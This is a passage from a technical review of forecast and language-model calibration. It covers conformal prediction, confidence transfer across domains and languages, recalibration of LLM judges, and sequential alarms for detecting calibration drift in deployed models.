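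A fixed model also becomes more out of date with time, which could reduce coverage without any shock. Questions that the shock doesn't affect can serve as a control. Suppose coverage falls from 76% to 60% for fuel and food prices, and from 77% to 73% for sports attendance. Ageing would explain about 4 points of the 16-point fall, leaving 12 for the shock. With 250 independent questions in each of the four groups, the standard error of that estimate is about 5.6 points, so the effect would be just significant. A simple statistical forecast on the same questions would also help show whether the shock was unusually hard to foresee, as comparisons with other forecasters did for the Bank of England.

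Researchers can also create the change themselves. *CausalDS* (2026) asked 12 models for 95% intervals for causal effects, using cleaner and noisier versions of the data. The models gave wider intervals for the noisier data, but not by enough. Most of the misses still occurred there, and in 72% of all misses the interval was centred about right but too narrow. The study doesn't test changes that can't be detected from the prompt, such as a shift in how the economy works.

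### Conformal prediction

The usual repair for intervals that are too narrow is conformal prediction, which widens them according to the model's errors on questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues calculate a score for each of n such calibration questions:

s = max(L − y, y − U)

L and U are the model's lower and upper bounds, and y is the true answer. The score is the distance by which the answer falls outside the interval, or a negative number if it falls inside. The analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position k as the correction, q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The new interval for any later question runs from L − q to U + q.

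With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 3, the analyst moves both ends of every later interval outwards by 3. If it is −1, the intervals were too wide, so the analyst moves both ends inwards by 1.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to have come in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument resembles the one behind rank histograms, and it holds even if the original intervals are poor.

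In FermiEval, the corrected intervals had close to their intended coverage at every level. Their interval scores also improved, by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width. Hobor and colleagues also brought most of their intervals close to 95% coverage. They used a multiplier instead of a fixed distance so that the correction could suit both percentages and salaries. The new interval extends q times the original width on each side of the model's estimate. Since q is typically between 2 and 5, the new intervals are typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, although Hobor and colleagues describe the expansion as 2 to 5 times. An interval from 18% to 22%, for example, would become at least 16 percentage points wide.

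Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but the formula gives a finite interval only with at least 19 questions for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each set of 100 questions for calibration, or at most 30. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the correction is the largest of the 30 scores, and about one such correction in 20 would leave the true coverage below 90.5%.

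Conformal prediction's guarantee also applies only to average coverage across all questions, so it doesn't provide conditional calibration. If a model's intervals contain the true value for 86% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, widening every interval by the same amount can raise overall coverage to 90% while leaving coverage of hard questions below 90%.

The method's most important limit is that it assumes exchangeability. Both studies took their calibration and test questions from the same pool, which makes the assumption reasonable there but leaves the method untested under a shift. If a correction gives exactly 90% coverage and normally distributed errors then triple in size, coverage falls to 42%. The Bank of England took the same risk when it based the width of its fan charts on past errors.

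A shift can also make corrected intervals too wide. *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns controls on the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, fitted a conformal limit on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the limit needlessly rejected work. Adaptive conformal inference brought it back to 90.0%. This method adjusts the miss rate it aims for after every outcome:

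new α = old α + 0.02 · (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the limit and 0 if it didn't. Each miss lowers α by 0.018, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.002. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits. But the method can adjust only as fast as outcomes arrive.

### When the model's settings change

Exchangeability can also fail when the questions stay the same but an operator changes how the model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested two settings that operators often change, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens, and lowering it makes the model favour them more.

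Doula and Mühlhäuser used eight small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. Here, conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of an interval. The set includes every answer whose probability is above a cutoff, chosen so that 90% of the sets contain the right answer. They combined three levels of precision with four temperatures to get 12 configurations. They then ran each model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and compared cutoffs fitted in that configuration with cutoffs fitted in the other 11. The table shows average coverage for the eight models.

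| Task | Same configuration | Other configurations, average | Other configurations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Sorting texts by topic (DBpedia-14) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth task, in which models choose functions on a phone, the average effects were only a few points.

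Changing the temperature alone can make prediction sets too small. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 gives four one-token answers probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the fitted cutoff is 10%, so the set contains the first three answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%. The same cutoff now keeps only two answers, although the model's knowledge and ranking haven't changed. Raising the temperature would instead make the sets too large, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found excess coverage in some cases.

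They also conclude that changing either temperature or quantization is enough to cause the problem, but their main experiments don't establish this. They hold one setting fixed when running the model, but average over cutoffs fitted with both settings changed. The results do show that the damage is hard to predict. On the topic task, averaged over the four running temperatures, worst-case coverage ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another.

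The simplest remedy is to fit a cutoff for every configuration that might be used and apply the most cautious one. This restored coverage in nearly all the tests. For one model on the commonsense questions, it kept an average of 1.85 answers out of five, about the same as with matched settings. A more elaborate method estimates the configuration from the model's output. For another model, it kept an average of 4.96 answers out of five, so it ruled out almost none. Neither method protects against a configuration that wasn't included.

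These figures don't carry over directly to the intervals in QuantSightBench. The audit works with token probabilities, which temperature changes by definition, while a stated interval is text, which temperature affects only by changing which tokens the model picks. Other settings clearly affect stated intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals covered 72.6% of outcomes at high reasoning effort and 65.4% at low effort. If errors are normally distributed, the high-effort intervals would need to be about 1.5 times as wide to cover 90% of outcomes. If the operator then switched to low effort to save money, widening the intervals by the same factor would give only about 84% coverage.

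## Language models' confidence when the subject, language or task changes

A language model that gives its answer an 80% probability of being right is making a forecast with two possible outcomes, right or wrong. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such confidence stays calibrated when the subject, language or task changes. Corrections fitted on one task often lost much of their benefit on another. In the largest of these tests, 16 labelled answers from the new task helped more than any correction fitted elsewhere. Most of the models were small and open.

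### A regression for yes/no forecasts

The tests that Galbraith and van Norden applied to the Bank of England's fan charts, using the probabilities of inflation at or below target and of GDP growth below 2.5%, also suit language models. Each forecast has a stated probability p and an outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a language model, p is the stated confidence and x is 1 if the answer is right. The analyst fits a straight line:

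x = a + b · p + error

If the probabilities are calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, answers given with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, and answers given with 50% confidence are right 55% of the time. If b is 0, the stated probabilities don't help predict which events will happen.

Galbraith and van Norden also split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − resolution

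The calibration error is the average squared difference between each stated probability and how often the event happens when the model states that probability. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall frequency. The calibrated model in the earlier example, which states 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, has a variance of 0.21, a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.17. Dividing resolution by variance puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and this model scores 0.19.

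The table shows their results for the fan charts that assumed market interest rates.

| Forecast | Calibration error | p-value for calibration | Resolution (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.127 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 0.106 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
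| GDP growth, two years ahead | 0.026 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Statistical significance doesn't show how large an error is. The test didn't reject the probabilities for GDP growth one year ahead, which were typically off by about 33 percentage points (the square root of 0.106), but it did reject those for inflation two years ahead, which were typically off by only 9 points. The charts did reasonably well on GDP when the forecast probability of weak growth was below 50%. Weak growth was much rarer than forecast when that probability was above about 80%, though few forecasts were that high. A straight line fits this curved pattern badly, which is a reason to plot accuracy at each level of confidence as well as fitting the line.

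### Calibrated overall but wrong in each subject

Suppose a model answers 500 history questions and 500 law questions. In each subject it states 60% confidence for half its answers and 80% for the other half.

| Stated confidence | History answers right | Law answers right | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A regression on all 1,000 answers gives an a of 0 and a b of 1, so the model looks perfect. To test conditional calibration, the analyst adds a feature known before the outcome. Here L is 1 for a law question and 0 for a history question:

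x = a + b · p + c · L + error

Now a is 0.10, b is 1 and c is −0.20. The model is 10 points underconfident in history and 10 points overconfident in law. The standard error of c is about 0.03, so the difference between the subjects is far too large to be due to chance. The dynamic quantile test uses the same idea.

If 80% of next month's questions are about law, answers with 60% confidence will be right 54% of the time, and answers with 80% confidence will be right 74% of the time. The model will be 6 points overconfident, even though its calibration within each subject hasn't changed. Recalibrating it on the original 1,000 answers wouldn't have helped, because it was already calibrated on those answers overall.

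Difficulty can have the same effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 popular models and found them overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. These errors partly cancel in a benchmark that mixes hard and easy tasks, so its overall result can understate the overconfidence that someone who asks only hard questions will see.

The regression can still miss errors if the analyst picks the wrong features. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but confuses minutes with hours in every wrong answer. Checking for that mistake would predict every error, but rescaling the confidence scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones because every answer has the same score.

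Their audit tests for such patterns without a list of groups. For each pair of prompts, it multiplies the two differences between outcome and confidence, and gives the product more weight if the prompts have similar features. The average over all pairs should be close to zero if the confidence is calibrated given those features, and positive if confidence tends to be wrong in the same direction on similar prompts. The audit never pairs two answers to the same prompt, since these often share a mistake. In seven simulations with calibrated confidence, a test at the 5% level raised false alarms 4.9% to 5.9% of the time.

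### Moving between languages and datasets

Like the classifiers that Ovadia and co-authors studied in 2019, language models seem to become less well calibrated under distribution shift. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises studies from 2022 and 2024 that found worse calibration outside English, especially in languages with little training data.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested both kinds of change on nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its method doesn't require the correct answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the researchers record whether the two answers agree. They then fit a rising step function that converts the model's token probability into the rate of agreement. A second version first trains a small predictor of agreement on the model's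 internal state, then recalibrates that predictor the same way. After calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

The language test used maths problems in eight languages, which were divided in four ways, such as Romance and non-Romance. The corrections were calibrated on one side of each division and tested on the other. They were also transferred between two maths datasets, and among three datasets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over models.

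| Source of confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Knowledge, same dataset | Knowledge, other dataset | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned predictor, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
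| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

Stated confidence, raw token probability and agreement barely differ between "same" and "other" because they were never fitted to a dataset. The recalibrated scores lost much of their advantage. On maths, the recalibrated token probabilities were worse than the raw ones, probably because the same token probability goes with a different rate of agreement in each dataset. The learned predictor lost less, but on maths it beat the raw token probabilities by less than 0.01.

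The models' average accuracy was about 84% on maths questions and 50% on knowledge questions. If nearly all the error in their raw stated confidence was overconfidence, that confidence fell only from about 98% to 90% on average. The comparison is rough because three of the nine models didn't take the knowledge tests.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on French questions and tested it in five other languages. The probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether the model's answer is right. They measured how well it ranked answers using AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish and 0.73 in Polish. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy,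 was 0.12 in French, 0.20 in Spanish and 0.24 in Polish.

They suggest that ranking gets worse as languages become less similar, and that calibration gets worse when the model's accuracy changes. The Spanish result doesn't fit the second explanation. The model was right 18% of the time in both French and Spanish, yet its calibration error was two-thirds higher in Spanish.

Other attempts to learn a transferable measure of confidence had mixed results. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports only a marginal loss when a method fitted on trivia questions was applied to other factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when moving between factual recall, logic and maths. The size of the change may not explain this difference, because *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports good calibration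 after a move from maths to factual questions. Its method trains a separate model to judge the main model's answers, using examples from several stages of the main model's training. *CALIBER* (2026) also improved calibration on new tasks after training on maths, but clear errors remained.

### Recalibrating a judge for a new domain

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and may accept an answer only if the judge's confidence is high enough. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a correction to that confidence works in a new domain. The test covered eight domains, including maths, coding and summarisation, with 40 answers in each. The judge stated the probability that each answer was right.

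They compared several corrections, of which the two simplest change the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

new log-odds = slope · old log-odds + shift

Platt scaling fits both the slope and the shift, while temperature scaling fits only the slope and sets the shift to zero. The main test used eight small open judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains, for a total of 448 transfers. The table shows the average change in the Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements.

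| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

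These judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving 50%. Even the best correction only brought the average to about 0.243. Much of the gain therefore probably came from pulling extreme confidence towards 50%, which temperature scaling can do without any information about the new domain. Platt scaling also learns how often answers are right in the old domain. In a fifth of the fits, its slope was almost zero, so the corrected probability was nearly the same for every answer.

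Platt scaling fitted on another domain was less useful for better judges and often made their scores worse. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a score of 0.299 (lower is better), and the scaling made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Scaling fitted on another domain raised its score by 0.052, whereas fitting on 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by 0.052. This result comes from only one strong judge, and each test used 24 answers, so the individual transfers are noisy.

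### Why a gap in accuracy settles little

Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing accuracy in two domains can't establish whether a correction from one can be reused in the other. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the rest a 75% chance, and is perfectly calibrated in the old domain. In one new domain, everything stays the same. In another, the answers it gave 25% are right 75% of the time, and those it gave 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains, but the average calibration error is 0 in the first new domain and 50 points in the second.

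A large gap in accuracy isn't conclusive either. Calibration error, measured as an average absolute difference, is at least the difference between accuracy and average confidence. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while average confidence stays at 80%, the error is at least 20 points. If average confidence also falls to 60%, the judge could still be perfectly calibrated.

In the 448 transfers, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labelled answers was a better predictor of the change, and still predicted it with the second model.

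Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower bound into a formal test for rejecting bad transfers. In simulations with 1,024 labelled answers per domain, the test detected only 13% of bad transfers. Since measuring the accuracy gap requires labels from the new domain anyway, a small set of labels is better used to fit a new correction.

### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting is meant to correct confidence without new labels. It fits the correction on answers from the old domain, but weights each answer by its question type's share of the new domain divided by that type's share of the old one. When law questions rise from 50% to 80% in the earlier example, each gets a weight of 1.6 and each history question gets 0.4. The weighted accuracy of answers with 60% confidence is then (0.4 × 70% + 1.6 × 50%)/2, or 54%, which is exactly their accuracy in the new mix.

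This works under three conditions:

- A given question and answer must have the same chance of being right in both domains. Reweighting fails if the model gets worse at law.
- Every kind of question in the new domain must also occur in the old one. No weighting of history and law can show how the model does in medicine.
- The estimated weights must be accurate, and there must be enough answers of the kinds that get large weights.

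Afrin and Shihab tested their reweighting method on artificial shifts. In one shift that met the method's conditions and made weighting necessary, reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same score as the exact weights gave. When they instead changed the link between confidence and correctness, reweighting made almost no difference.

On the real domains, weighted Platt scaling gave the same average score as ordinary Platt scaling. A classifier could tell the old domain's questions from the new one's almost perfectly by their wording, so the domains barely overlapped. No old question resembled the new domain much more than the other old questions did, so they all got nearly equal weights. Because the second condition, that the domains overlap, wasn't met, the lack of improvement isn't evidence that the link between confidence and correctness had changed.

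A correction for label shift, which assumes that only the share of right answers has changed, raised the Brier score by 0.023 on average and made 49% of the transfers worse. Any correction made without new labels has to rely on some assumption. For example, two domains could have the same questions and stated confidence, but with 25% of answers right in one and 75% in the other. A correction would give both domains the same probability, which would be at least 25 points off in one of them.

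### Repairing confidence without new labels

Dey and colleagues propose a repair method, part of a system called RADAR, that rests on a different assumption. They train a probe on labelled answers from the old domain, run it on 500 unlabelled prompts from the new one, and fit an increasing function from the model's original confidence to the probe's predictions. After that, they need only this function to correct the model's confidence.

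The tests used two 3-billion-parameter models and covered changes of difficulty, task and subject. The squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than with a similar correction fitted on labels from the old domain. Using the probe directly was better still in all six settings, because it can distinguish between answers that have the same original confidence.

The repair can work with a poor probe if the probe's errors cancel out among answers with the same confidence. In a simulation of three probes with the same overall accuracy, two had errors that cancelled out, and their repairs were almost perfect. The third was always 8 points off in the same direction, and this bias carried over into the repair. Finding out which kind a probe is requires some labels from the new domain. When Dey and colleagues moved another version of the repair to harder maths problems, it clearly helped one model but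 not the other.

They therefore use labelled answers to decide whether to adopt a repair. Their test is a bet like those in the inflation study by Grob and colleagues, and its e-value grows when the repaired confidence has a lower squared error than the original. In 47,400 trials on stored results, this rule adopted a better score 43% of the time, while a more conventional statistical bound did so 15% of the time.

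Lower error doesn't guarantee better decisions. If the penalty for reviewing an answer is a tenth of the penalty for accepting a wrong one, a system should accept answers with at least 90% confidence and send the rest for review. In one of the maths tests, the repair lowered a model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. Afrin and Shihab found a milder effect when Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below their 50% threshold and raised the average decision penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

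### A predictor applied to a new agent

Confidence estimates can also come from a separate program. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) audits a predictor that estimates during a coding agent's run whether the agent will succeed. To save money, the predictor stops the run once its confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. The main data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Cao trained the predictor on runs from nine agents at a time and tested it on runs from the tenth.

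Across all predictions of success, average confidence was only 2 points above the actual success rate. But for the agent based on GPT-5 mini, the predictor's confidence was 97% and it was right in only 78% of 235 cases. That agent accounted for about 10% of all predictions of success and 39% of those that were wrong. The agent's lower success rate explains some of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the gap was still 14 points after Cao adjusted the odds for that rate.

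Predictions of failure were overconfident by 11 points overall. All 25 predictions that one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, would fail were wrong, and without them the gap would have been about 4 points.

Cao then trained a single predictor on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. The typical difference in calibration between the two agents was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 points for failure, both below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a broad problem. Success for GPT-5 mini and failure for Claude Opus 4.6 still stood out.

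The second is much less certain. The predictor was wrong about six of 41 failures for Opus 4.6, when its confidence implied one or two errors. If its confidence were calibrated, the chance of at least six errors would be about 0.003. But Cao examined 20 combinations of agent and outcome, so the result narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The error kept the same sign in all eight usable pairings, but these reuse many of the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

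Neither result was replicated on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor never became confident enough there to predict success for GPT-5 mini, so that case remained untested, and the error for Opus 4.6 didn't meet Cao's criterion for persistence.

### Which signal to use

Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers has the best record when conditions change. In tests by Zollo and colleagues, this method had the lowest error in a new language or dataset. It needs neither labels nor access to token probabilities, but in those tests it took 100 extra answers per question. Its error was also about four times as large on knowledge questions as on maths. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the method will assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

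Sampling helps less if the analyst then uses the model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) usually took four samples and averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. The expected calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar tasks and 30.5 on new ones. Extra training reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error was still nearly twice as high on new tasks.

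Studies have reached different conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Kim and Kang cite a 2023 study that found stated confidence better and a 2024 study that found token probabilities better for less common questions. Their own experiment suggests that the conflict is partly due to the method of measurement. When they changed only the prompt used to read the token probability, the signal with the lower ECE switched in 8 of 20 settings. The average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the average for stated confidence stayed at 0.70.

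Stated confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers, either as their own replies or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answers appeared as their own. A model that is calibrated when answering questions may therefore be miscalibrated when judging someone else's answers.

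The same study compared stated percentages with the probability of the token "true" when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct. In the ordinary chat format, the average ECE was about 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the token probability. Both figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong.

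### What developers don't report

These studies provide little evidence about the newest commercial models, and the models' developers don't supply it either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine model reports they reviewed, though they describe the review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include such results and documented how training on human feedback affected calibration.

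The omission is hard to justify by the effort involved. ECE and Brier scores require only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether it is right, and most current benchmarks already supply both. Long, open-ended answers are harder to score because several may be acceptable or one may be partly right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score where the existing measures work.

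One overall score would miss an error confined to law questions or to a single language. A minimal report would therefore contain:

- the model version and settings, the exact prompt, and whether the confidence is stated, a token probability or a rate of agreement;
- the rule for deciding that an answer is right;
- accuracy and average confidence for each subject, language and level of difficulty, with the number of questions;
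- the Brier score and AUROC as well as the ECE, and a plot of accuracy against confidence;
- results on at least one subject and one language that the developer didn't use to fit any correction.

At an accuracy of about 70%, 500 independent questions per group would measure the gap between confidence and accuracy to within about 4 points.

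## Alarms for deployed models when outcomes are few or late

A calibration report describes a model as it was when it was tested. After release, the questions, the users and the model's settings can all change, so the operator needs an alarm that can run for years with few false positives. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for using such alarms on deployed language models. When one goes off, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions.

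The e-value tests of inflation forecasts can run indefinitely, but every forecast eventually gets an outcome. Many of a language model's answers are never checked, and those that are checked are often not typical.

### Testing for a change in the PITs

PITMonitor, the monitor that Farran proposed, tests whether the distribution of the PITs has changed, not whether it is uniform. It replaces each PIT with its rank among all the PITs so far, and turns the rank into a p-value:

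pₜ = (rank − 1 + V) / t

Here t is the number of PITs so far and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first three PITs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and the fourth is 0.6, the fourth has rank 3, and its p-value is a random number between 0.50 and 0.75. As long as the PITs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every rank is equally likely and the p-values are uniform. This holds even if the forecasts are always too low and all the PITs fall between 0.5 and 1.

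PITMonitor then bets against uniform p-values, much as the inflation tests bet against uniform PITs. It sorts the p-values into 100 bins, each starting with a count of 1. The payout on a new p-value is 100 times its bin's share of the earlier counts, so if the bin has 3% of the counts, the payout is 3.

Nobody knows in advance when a change will happen, so PITMonitor starts a new bet at every observation. The bet that starts at observation s gets a share of 1/(s(s + 1)) of the initial capital. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. Updating the total takes one step:

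new total = payout · (old total + share of the bet that starts now)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches 20, which by Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. To estimate when the change happened, PITMonitor takes each possible date and compares two explanations of the p-values since then, one in which all the bins have equal probabilities and one in which they can differ. The estimate is the date with the strongest evidence for unequal probabilities.

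PITMonitor raises no alarm for a stable bias, so an operator who has already corrected for one is alerted only to new problems. It also raises no alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the start, so the operator needs an ordinary calibration test as well. An improvement in calibration can also raise an alarm. If a developer corrects a model's overconfidence, its PITs move from the edges towards the middle, and PITMonitor detects that shift as readily as the reverse. Comparing PIT histograms from before and after the estimated date of the change shows whether calibration improved or worsened.

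A change in the mix of questions can have the same effect, for example when a model that is underconfident about history and overconfident about law gets more law questions.

### How quickly it responds

Farran tested PITMonitor on a synthetic regression problem, not on a language model. A small neural network learned to predict a number with a normal distribution around it. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The table compares PITMonitor's average delays with those of ADWIN, a simpler detector that looks for a change in a signal's average between older and newer data.

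| Type of change | PITMonitor: delay | ADWIN: delay | PITMonitor: error in the estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 77 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Gradual | 189 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Slowly spreading | 1,919 | 115 | 1,839 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and ADWIN in 0.9%. ADWIN was therefore better on both measures, but its low false-alarm rate applies only to the 2,500 observations before the change. ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within each window of data, but the windows keep accumulating, so it doesn't guarantee a low chance of false alarms over a stream that runs for years.

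The reported detection rates, 96.2% for PITMonitor and 99.1% for ADWIN, add little to this comparison because each is 100% minus the detector's false-alarm rate. Every detector stopped at its first alarm, so a stream with a false alarm couldn't count as a detection, and both detectors found the change in all the remaining streams.

ADWIN's speed suggests that the changes affected the size of the model's errors as well as its calibration. PITMonitor should have an advantage when a model becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same, but the simulation didn't include such a case.

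A delay of 77 observations is short for a model that answers thousands of questions a day, if somebody checks the answers. For quarterly inflation forecasts, it would be 19 years. The slowly spreading change is probably the most relevant to language models, which may lose calibration in one subject long before the others. The change came in three steps, each affecting more of the possible inputs, and on average the alarm came after the last step. The estimated date of the change was also far off, because the method tends to pick the strongest change instead of the earliest.

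Running a separate monitor for each subject would help, but with ten subjects, the Bonferroni correction raises each threshold from 20 to 200. A bet that grows by 20% per observation would take about 13 more observations to reach the higher threshold.

### Changes after a long stable period

The longer a model has been stable, the more evidence PITMonitor needs to raise an alarm. The bet that starts at observation 2,500 has about one part in 6 million of the capital, so it must grow 125-million-fold to set off the alarm by itself. A long record also makes the bets adapt more slowly, as in the inflation tests.

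Suppose the old p-values are spread evenly over the 100 bins, and then every new one lands in the same bin. The bet that starts at the change would set off the alarm by itself after 38 new observations if the change followed 2,500 stable ones, and after 117 if it followed 25,000.

The signal also fades while the evidence builds up. New PITs join the pool against which later PITs are ranked, so PITs that were unusual just after the change gradually become ordinary. If the change is small, the alarm may never go off.

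The Bank of England based the width of its fan charts on the previous ten years of forecast errors, and this rule was slow to respond for a similar reason. However, it dropped each error after ten years, while PITMonitor keeps every p-value. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the counts from time to time.

A test against a fixed limit doesn't have to learn what is normal. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, monitor a question-answering service in which a language model returns a set of possible answers. A miss is a set that leaves out the right answer, and the alarm goes off when misses exceed an agreed rate b. After each query, the capital changes as follows:

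new capital = old capital · (1 + λ · (miss − b))

Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the stake, set before the query. If b is 10% and λ is 2, a miss multiplies the capital by 2.8 and a hit multiplies it by 0.8. The default version spreads its bets over many starting times. In simulations, it detected 99.8% of harmful changes that began after 50,000 harmless queries.

The fixed limit also prevents most alarms about harmless changes. Dubey and Huo simulated three shifts that altered the model's scores without causing any extra misses. A general test for change raised alarms in 14%, 96% and 97% of the streams, while their test raised them in 0.3%. But if the limit were 10%, their test would miss a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 9%.

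### Finding out what changed

For yes/no forecasts, an operator can test for a particular kind of miscalibration. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) describe each kind by the slope and shift that Platt scaling would apply to the log-odds to correct it. Calibrated forecasts have a slope of 1 and a shift of 0, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. For a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in photographs, they estimated a slope of 0.17 and a shift of about −0.12, which would correct a stated 99% to about 66%.

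Their monitor is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control. After each outcome, the chart divides the outcome's probability under the suspected error by its probability under calibrated forecasts, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum that can't fall below zero. Suppose the operator wants to know if the true odds have fallen to half the stated odds, so that a stated 80% now means 67%. A wrong answer then adds 0.51 and a right one subtracts 0.18. The sum tends to fall if the model is right 80% of the time and to rise if it is right 67% of the time.

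CUSUM charts usually control the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one, so they eventually raise one. Dubey and Huo set the thresholds of a CUSUM and a related detector for 5,000 queries, and the false-alarm rate at that point was about 5%. By 20,000 queries, it had risen to between 19% and 27%.

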